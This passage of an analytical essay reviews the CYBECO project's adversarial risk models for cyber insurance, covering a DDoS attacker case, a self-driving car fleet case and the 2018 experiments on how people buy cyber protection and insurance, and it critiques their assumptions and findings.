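The Attacker's own estimates are slightly more optimistic than the Defender's, but they raise his average gain to only about €1,900. An Attacker who cared about average profit would not attack, and the company could save the €7,200. He would still attack if the company had 5 Gbps of protection.

The Attacker's assumed love of risk makes an attack on the 10 Gbps service more plausible, but it doesn't explain the forecast in the table. Each attempt has the same odds, and he is penalized only once if detected, so he should nearly always make all 30 attempts if one is worth making, and none otherwise. The simulated Attackers instead chose every number from 1 to 30 and never chose zero. We would expect this if the program drew one random result for each number of attempts and picked the highest, instead of comparing averages, because at least one of 30 random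 results will almost always beat not attacking. The article's data-centre example also seems to overstate the chance of attack because it leaves out the averaging.

The forecast for 10 Gbps averages 21 attempts, which would cost the company about €25,300. Paying another €7,200 for the larger service to prevent them is worthwhile if the probability of such a campaign is above roughly 28%. A Defender could discuss this probability with her colleagues much more easily than the exponent in the Attacker's utility function.

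Since the data are masked, the strange premiums may have little to do with the real company. Masking doesn't explain the risk-seeking utility function or the scattered attack numbers, though, and anyone who reuses the template should correct both. The case is still a good guide to which quantities a company needs and how they fit together, but its recommended purchases are not advice for other companies of the same size.

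The DDoS inputs also need replacing because they are about a decade old. Ríos Insua and Camacho point out in an undated Spanish overview, *Modelos matemáticos para la gestión de la ciberseguridad*, that badly secured household and office devices have made these attacks increasingly destructive. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used such devices against Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and Spotify unreachable. This trend affects the advice. If the competitor's platform averaged 10 Gbps instead of 5, nearly half of his attempts would get past the 10 Gbps service. Each attempt would earn him about €18,600 on average, so he would attack even if he were not risk-seeking.

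### Models for insurers

In the case study, the premiums are fixed and the insurer makes no decisions. Ríos Insua and colleagues suggest that insurers could use the model to find the most the company would pay for a policy, by raising its price until the company stops buying it. They left for future work whether an insurer should grant a policy and how insurers should buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies.

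According to its closing report, CYBECO later produced models for both companies and insurers. The publications CORDIS lists for the project include a 2018 paper by Ríos Insua, Couce Vieira and Kreshnik Musaraj on risk analysis problems in the economics of cyber insurance. The project's book, *Security Risk Models for Cyber Insurance* (Routledge), contains the model for companies, a model for insurers designing products, and a second case study on dividing a budget between controls and insurance. In these models, ARA covers the behaviour of companies and insurers as well as attackers.

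An insurer has a harder forecasting problem than the company in the case. AXA Research Fund's *cybersecurity risk and how to manage them* points out that a client's risk may be quite different a few months after the insurer issues the policy, and that experienced cyber underwriters are scarce. A single incident can also hit many clients at once. The NotPetya malware affected thousands of organisations and, by an estimate Vassileiadis and colleagues cite, cost more than €8 billion. Such losses are a large part of why insurers need reinsurance, and a model with one company and one competitor can't represent them.

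Researchers outside the group have since tried to solve the buyer's and the seller's problems together. In *Bi-level optimization of security investment and insurance pricing*, Zhang, Chronopoulos and Kyriakou (2026) model an organisation that chooses its controls, upgrades and insurance, and an insurer that pursues its own aims, and they derive the best strategy for each. This improves on a fixed price list, because an insurer in such a model would not charge €300 for a policy with expected payouts of €18,800.

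### Later work on attackers

The group has also applied ARA to narrower security problems. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), partly funded by CYBECO, deals with attackers inside the organisation. In *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2020), Redondo and Ríos Insua studied malware whose makers disguise its code. Older antivirus tools look for known signatures in a file, so they miss programs that keep changing their code. Redondo and Ríos Insua first built a standard detector as a benchmark and showed how such malware weakens it. They then modelled an adversary who adapts the malware to get past the detector, whereas the company case treated viruses as chance events.

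Ríos Insua and Camacho describe a version of the small-company model with two attackers, which may be criminals, competitors or states. This version separates controls that prevent an attack from those that help the company recover. They also describe a model for attacks through suppliers, as when hackers reached the American retailer Target through its air-conditioning contractor and stole the data of 70 million customers. That model estimates the chance that each supplier is attacked and the chance that the attack spreads to the company. Companies rarely disclose serious attacks, so experts have to supply some of the probabilities.

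Some of this work has reached a commercial product. Ravines (2022) reports in *Modeling of individual and aggregated cyber risk* that Ríos Insua's team at ICMAT joined the company DeNexus to develop DeRISK, its software for measuring cyber risk.

### A fleet of self-driving cars

The most detailed successor, *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024), divides a system into connected blocks. Each block has a probability that an attack enters there and a probability that its defences fail. A computer simulates how an attack moves between blocks and adds up the damage. For AI blocks, the failure probabilities can come from tests. In one test of an image classifier, deliberately distorting the images by a given amount left accuracy at about 87% without a defence and 93% with one, so the failure probabilities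 would be 0.13 and 0.07.

Their example is a company that rents out self-driving cars. A terrorist group or a criminal gang might alter road signs or data to fool a car's perception system, and the terrorists might also jam its GPS. There are two rival fleets, and each attacker picks the target with the highest expected utility, or attacks nobody. Better defences can therefore protect the company by making its rivals more attractive targets by comparison. This effect didn't arise in the 2021 case because the only attacker was interested in no other company.

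The owner has €3,400 to spend and must by law insure the cars against damage. The three possible controls are a firewall, a module that makes the AI harder to fool, and a combined system for software updates and intrusion detection. A more expensive policy also covers the time when cars are out of service. That makes 16 packages, of which 12 are feasible.

| Package | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
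| Basic insurance, AI module, updates and detection | €2,300 | €22,835 |
| Wider insurance, AI module, firewall | €2,950 | €43,919 |
| Basic insurance, AI module, firewall | €1,800 | €48,186 |

The first package is the best. With it, the owner has a 5% chance of losing more than €59,520 in a year, compared with €1.32 million with only the compulsory insurance. Choosing updates and detection instead of the firewall costs €500 more and reduces the expected loss by about €25,000. The wider insurance costs €1,150 and saves much less.

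The utility function in this case really is risk averse, unlike the one in the 2021 case. Camacho and colleagues varied the degree of risk aversion by a factor of 10,000, and the best package stayed the same. They give no such result for the attackers' preferences. They also hold the rivals' defences fixed, because the company knows little about them. If the rivals bought the same protection, some of the attackers driven away by the company's defences might come back.

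## Do people buy cyber insurance as the model assumes?

An adviser can recommend the package with the highest expected utility even if no company would choose it unaided, so companies' poor choices are no evidence against the framework as a source of advice. The proposal that an insurer could use the model to find the highest price a company would pay requires predicting what companies will buy, so it works only if real buyers also maximise expected utility. Vassileiadis and colleagues explain that CYBECO ran a large experiment partly to test the models' assumptions about purchases.

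### The experiment

Between June and August 2018, 4,800 people in Germany, Poland, Spain and the UK took part online. CYBECO's *Codebook* (2019) describes their role as head of IT in a small or medium-sized company. Each received 650 virtual coins, exchangeable for euros at the end. A cyberattack would reduce the value of the company's data and so the participant's pay.

Participants first visited an online shop. Basic protection was free, while advanced protection cost coins and halved the probability of an attack. Participants could also choose a basic insurance policy, a premium policy with a higher payout, or no insurance. This gave six possible combinations of protection and insurance.

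They then registered for a conference on a website, and the software scored how riskily they behaved, from 0 (safest) to 1. Six possible password faults, such as having no capital letter, together counted for 0.4. Filling in seven optional personal details counted for 0.3, not opening the privacy policy for 0.15, and not logging out for another 0.15. Someone who chose a password of eight lower-case letters, filled in every field, did not open the privacy policy and logged out would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65, which is close to the average. Riskier behaviour raised the probability of an attack. A random draw then determined whether one happened, and participants played a second round.

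The researchers randomly varied the threat participants read about and how their insurance was priced. Half the participants read that a computer virus was spreading online and might affect their company, and the other half read that a criminal might deliberately target the company. For half the participants, the premium fell if they bought advanced protection, while for the others it stayed the same.

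Suppose an attack has a 20% probability and a policy pays 200 coins. The average payout is 40 coins, which was the standard price. Advanced protection cuts the probability to 10% and the average payout to 20 coins. The buyer would then pay 20 coins with a tied premium but still pay 40, twice the average payout, with an untied one. A second price list raised both premiums, and a third changed only the price of the premium policy.

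### Too much protection and too much insurance

*Developing and Validating a Behavioural Model of Cyberinsurance Adoption* (Branley-Bell, Gómez and colleagues, 2021) reports that 83.4% of participants bought advanced protection and 93% bought insurance. The most popular combination was advanced protection with the premium policy, which was also the safest and most expensive.

To find out whether this was too much, Gómez González estimated each person's attitude to risk from a series of choices between two bags of ten balls. A ball from bag A paid 200 or 160 coins, and a ball from bag B paid 385 or 10. The number of high-paying balls in both bags rose from one choice to the next. Someone who cares only about averages switches to B when there are five, because B then pays 197.5 coins on average and A pays 180. A more cautious person switches later. The switching point gives a value for *r*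 in the utility function

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

where a higher *r* means more aversion to risk. Someone who waits until there are seven high-paying balls has an *r* between about 0.41 and 0.68. With this function, Gómez González could work out which of the six combinations was best for each person.

Only 5.3% of participants with untied premiums chose their best combination of protection and insurance. Choosing at random would have picked it about 17% of the time, so the errors were systematic. Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* that people often bought more protection and insurance than was economically optimal.

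However, the low figure is largely due to one product. With untied premiums, advanced protection was not worth its price for anyone, yet about 81% of this group bought it, so at most 19% could have chosen correctly, whatever insurance they chose. The researchers set that price, and a lower price would have made many of the same people look rational. Participants may also have thought that a good head of IT should buy security, especially with coins they had just received for free.

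The result is still a problem for predicting demand from expected utility. Higher prices had a modest effect. With the price list that raised both premiums, the share buying the premium policy fell from 54.7% to 50.2% as people switched to the cheaper policy, but the share without insurance hardly changed (6.6% and 6.7%). An insurer that charged the most a rational buyer would pay would have set its price too low for many of these participants.

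### Tying the premium to protection

Tied premiums raised the share buying advanced protection from 81.5% to 88.0% and the share buying the premium policy from 48.1% to 54.5%. Because the researchers assigned the prices at random, these differences are good evidence that the discount changed what people bought. They also support the assumption in the small-company case that insurers can use premiums to encourage better controls.

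Gómez González also found that tied premiums raised the share of participants choosing their best combination from 5.3% to 8.0%. The 2025 paper presents this as more rational decision-making, but that interpretation is doubtful because the discount changed which combination was best for some participants, as well as what people chose. For some very cautious participants, the best combination became advanced protection with the premium policy, which was already the most popular choice. The share choosing their best combination could therefore have risen even if nobody had changed their purchase. Even with tied premiums, 92% of the group chose something else.

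### Random and targeted attacks

Participants saw the same probability whether the threat was a virus or a criminal. Once the probability and damage of an attack are fixed, its origin makes no difference to someone who maximises expected utility.

The published accounts disagree about how the type of attack affected purchases. Gómez González estimates that 86.0% of people bought advanced protection against the random attack and 83.6% against the targeted one, with no significant difference in insurance. The suggested explanation is optimism bias, people's belief that no criminal would bother with them. Branley-Bell, Gómez and colleagues found no significant effect on purchases of either protection or insurance. In 2019, Vassileiadis and colleagues had reported that people bought more of both under the threat of a targeted attack.

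All three accounts concern the same experiment. The difference reported in the thesis is small, its p-value of 0.046 is just under the usual 5% threshold, and it was one of seven hypotheses, so the type of attack probably had little effect. Even if the difference is real, it isn't necessarily irrational, since a participant might reasonably doubt that a product would stop a determined criminal as often as it would stop a virus.

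The second round gives clearer evidence of a mistake. The two rounds were independent, so an attack in the first was no reason to expect one in the second. Yet Vassileiadis and colleagues report that people who were attacked in the first round generally bought more protection in the second, though a minority (15.1%) lost confidence in the protection and bought less.

### What predicted the choice of policy

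Branley-Bell, Gómez and colleagues also looked for psychological explanations, combining two theories. In protection motivation theory, people protect themselves if they think a threat is serious and likely, and the remedy is effective, affordable and within their abilities. In the theory of planned behaviour, people act on intentions, which depend on their attitudes, what others expect of them and how much control they feel they have.

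Participants rated statements from both theories on a five-point scale. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together and uses groups of answers to measure traits that cannot be observed directly, such as confidence in one's abilities.

The strongest link was between buying advanced protection and choosing the premium insurance policy. People were also more likely to choose the premium policy if they thought insurance worked, had a positive attitude to it, or believed that people important to them wanted them to have it. Those who liked taking risks bought less of both products. People who thought an attack would be severe, or felt able to protect themselves, were more likely to buy advanced protection.

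Feeling vulnerable to an attack predicted neither purchase, so a better estimate of the probability of an attack, which ARA offers, may not persuade people to buy. But the questionnaire is a weak test of this because it asked about participants' own online accounts, while the purchases were for an imaginary company with a stated probability of attack.

Participants also answered it after buying their policies and learning whether they had been attacked. Someone who has just bought the premium policy may rate insurance more highly to justify the purchase, so some of the links could exist because the purchase affected the attitude.

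Because only 7% of participants had no insurance, the researchers grouped them with buyers of the basic policy. The model can therefore explain why people chose the premium policy over something cheaper, but not why so many real companies have no cyber insurance.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because an insurer will bear part of the loss. If it were common, selling more cyber insurance could make computer systems less safe. Gómez González compared how people with different policies behaved:

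| Insurance chosen | Also bought advanced protection | Average riskiness online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 0.645 |
| Basic | 79.5% | 0.649 |
| Premium | 91.2% | 0.640 |

The last column covers only participants with untied premiums. The differences there are not significant, and they are estimated quite precisely. The 95% interval for the gap between premium buyers and the uninsured, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.036 safer to 0.026 riskier. A single password fault adds 0.067, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

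The middle column suggests that buying insurance and buying protection are positively correlated. Pricing may explain part of this correlation, since participants with tied premiums got cheaper insurance if they bought advanced protection.

Gómez and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that insured people "maintain or enhance" their security practices. The comparison in the table doesn't establish this, because participants chose their own insurance. Careful people may be more likely to buy insurance. If insurance made them slightly less careful, they could end up behaving just like the uninsured.

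Credit card insurance shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Gómez González cites research in which owners reported 4.8% of UK cards lost or stolen each year, but only 2.7% of insured cards. This is probably because cautious people buy the insurance, since having it is unlikely to stop people from losing their cards.

Random assignment would separate the two effects. Researchers could let everyone choose a policy or none, then honour a random half of the purchases. Comparing buyers who got insurance with buyers who didn't would measure moral hazard. Comparing the buyers who didn't get insurance with people who chose none would show whether buyers are more careful to begin with.

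The random prices in the CYBECO experiment can't give a useful estimate of moral hazard, because they changed the share of participants buying the premium policy by only about five percentage points. An estimate based on them would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Participants in the experiment also had little to gain from being careless. A weaker password saves only a few seconds, while a company that postpones updates or backups saves money. The employee who picks a password may not even know that the company has cyber insurance. Moral hazard is more likely to appear in the security budget. The insured participants spent more on protection, but they bought it on the same page as the insurance, so this is weak evidence of whether a company keeps up its spending after several insured years.

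The experiment also couldn't observe how much care people take after an attack. In the theoretical model of *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance tends to weaken a company's efforts to prevent a breach but strengthen its efforts to limit the damage afterwards. The balance depends on how the policy divides the loss between the insurer and the company.

### Panel members and company buyers

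In the experiment, 93% of participants bought insurance, a far higher share than Swiss Re estimates for small companies. They bought too much insurance, whereas the usual worry about the market is that there is too little.

The participants are part of the explanation. They came from an online panel, about 70% were aged 16 to 34, and they could lose only their payment for taking part. Only 9.4% were self-employed, and this group, probably the most similar to small-business buyers, bought less. Gómez González's estimates imply that their odds of choosing no insurance over the basic policy were about 1.9 times those of employees, and that their odds of buying advanced protection were about 40% lower.

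The shop was also much simpler than a real insurance market. It showed every product on one page, with its price and effect, and the policy always paid. For *Cyber Insurance from the stakeholder's perspective*, Branley-Bell, Coventry and Briggs (2022) interviewed people who make cybersecurity decisions in businesses and people who market security products, including insurance. They found that complicated decision-making inside companies makes policies hard to obtain or renew. Companies must also weigh insurance against other security spending, with little data on the risk, and some don't trust insurers. But legal obligations encourage companies to insure. The researchers call for clearer policy wording, better risk assessment and lower premiums.

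Trust in insurers mattered in both the interviews and the experiment. In the experiment, participants were more likely to choose the premium policy if they agreed with statements that insurance works, one of which was that insurers can be trusted to pay a claim. The small-company case, however, assumes that the insurer always pays the agreed share of the loss. An analyst could add a probability that the insurer refuses. For a company that doubts its insurer, going without a policy might then have the highest expected utility.

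A company without cyber insurance may still have wanted it. Infosecurity Magazine's *The State of Cyber Insurance 2025* (2025) cites a report that Jaguar Land Rover had no active cyber policy when it was attacked in August 2025, because it had tried and failed to finalise one. The attack cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. The retailer Marks & Spencer, attacked that April, did have cover. Both companies are very large, so they are poor evidence about small ones.

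The experiment is still of some use for prediction. It measured the effect of tied premiums by comparing similar groups, so that effect may carry over to companies better than the overall level of purchases does. The 93% figure should not be used as a forecast of demand.

### The CYBECO Toolbox

CYBECO turned its model into an online calculator, the Toolbox. Users enter their company's size and other characteristics, the threats it faces, and the controls and insurance products it is considering. The Toolbox then recommends a combination of controls and insurance that fits the budget and other limits. About 50 users tried it in two focus groups, which led to improvements in its appearance. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project revised the Toolbox after these groups and expert reviews, then released its expert and non-expert versions as version 2.0.

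A second experiment, run in the same four countries in September and October 2018, tested a mock-up of the results page with 2,078 people who were self-employed or worked in small or medium-sized companies. CYBECO's second *Codebook* (2019) notes that half of them had bought protection for their companies and a quarter had bought cyber insurance. They were much closer to real buyers than the first group, although they too were spending coins the researchers gave them.

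The page ranked the five best combinations of protection and insurance. Participants saw one of five versions:

- average losses
- average losses, with a prominent message that experts recommended the first option and a button to buy it
- average income instead of losses
- losses with and without an attack, shown separately
- income with and without an attack, shown separately.

Only 30% said they had bought the recommended combination, compared with the 20% expected if everyone had picked one of the five at random. Vassileiadis and colleagues report that the others understood the ranking but preferred a different level of protection, cover or price. They conclude that people used the Toolbox for information rather than deferring to it as an expert.

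Some of these people may have been right to ignore the recommendation. The first three versions showed only averages, and a cautious buyer can reasonably accept a higher average cost to avoid a large loss. Only the last two versions gave participants enough information to work out the best choice for their own attitude to risk. A tool that ranked the options by each user's stated attitude to risk would be a fairer test of whether people accept advice based on expected utility.

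CORDIS also mentions a third experiment but gives no details. Gómez González's thesis includes a laboratory study of forecasting that took place in the project's last month, and this was probably the third experiment.
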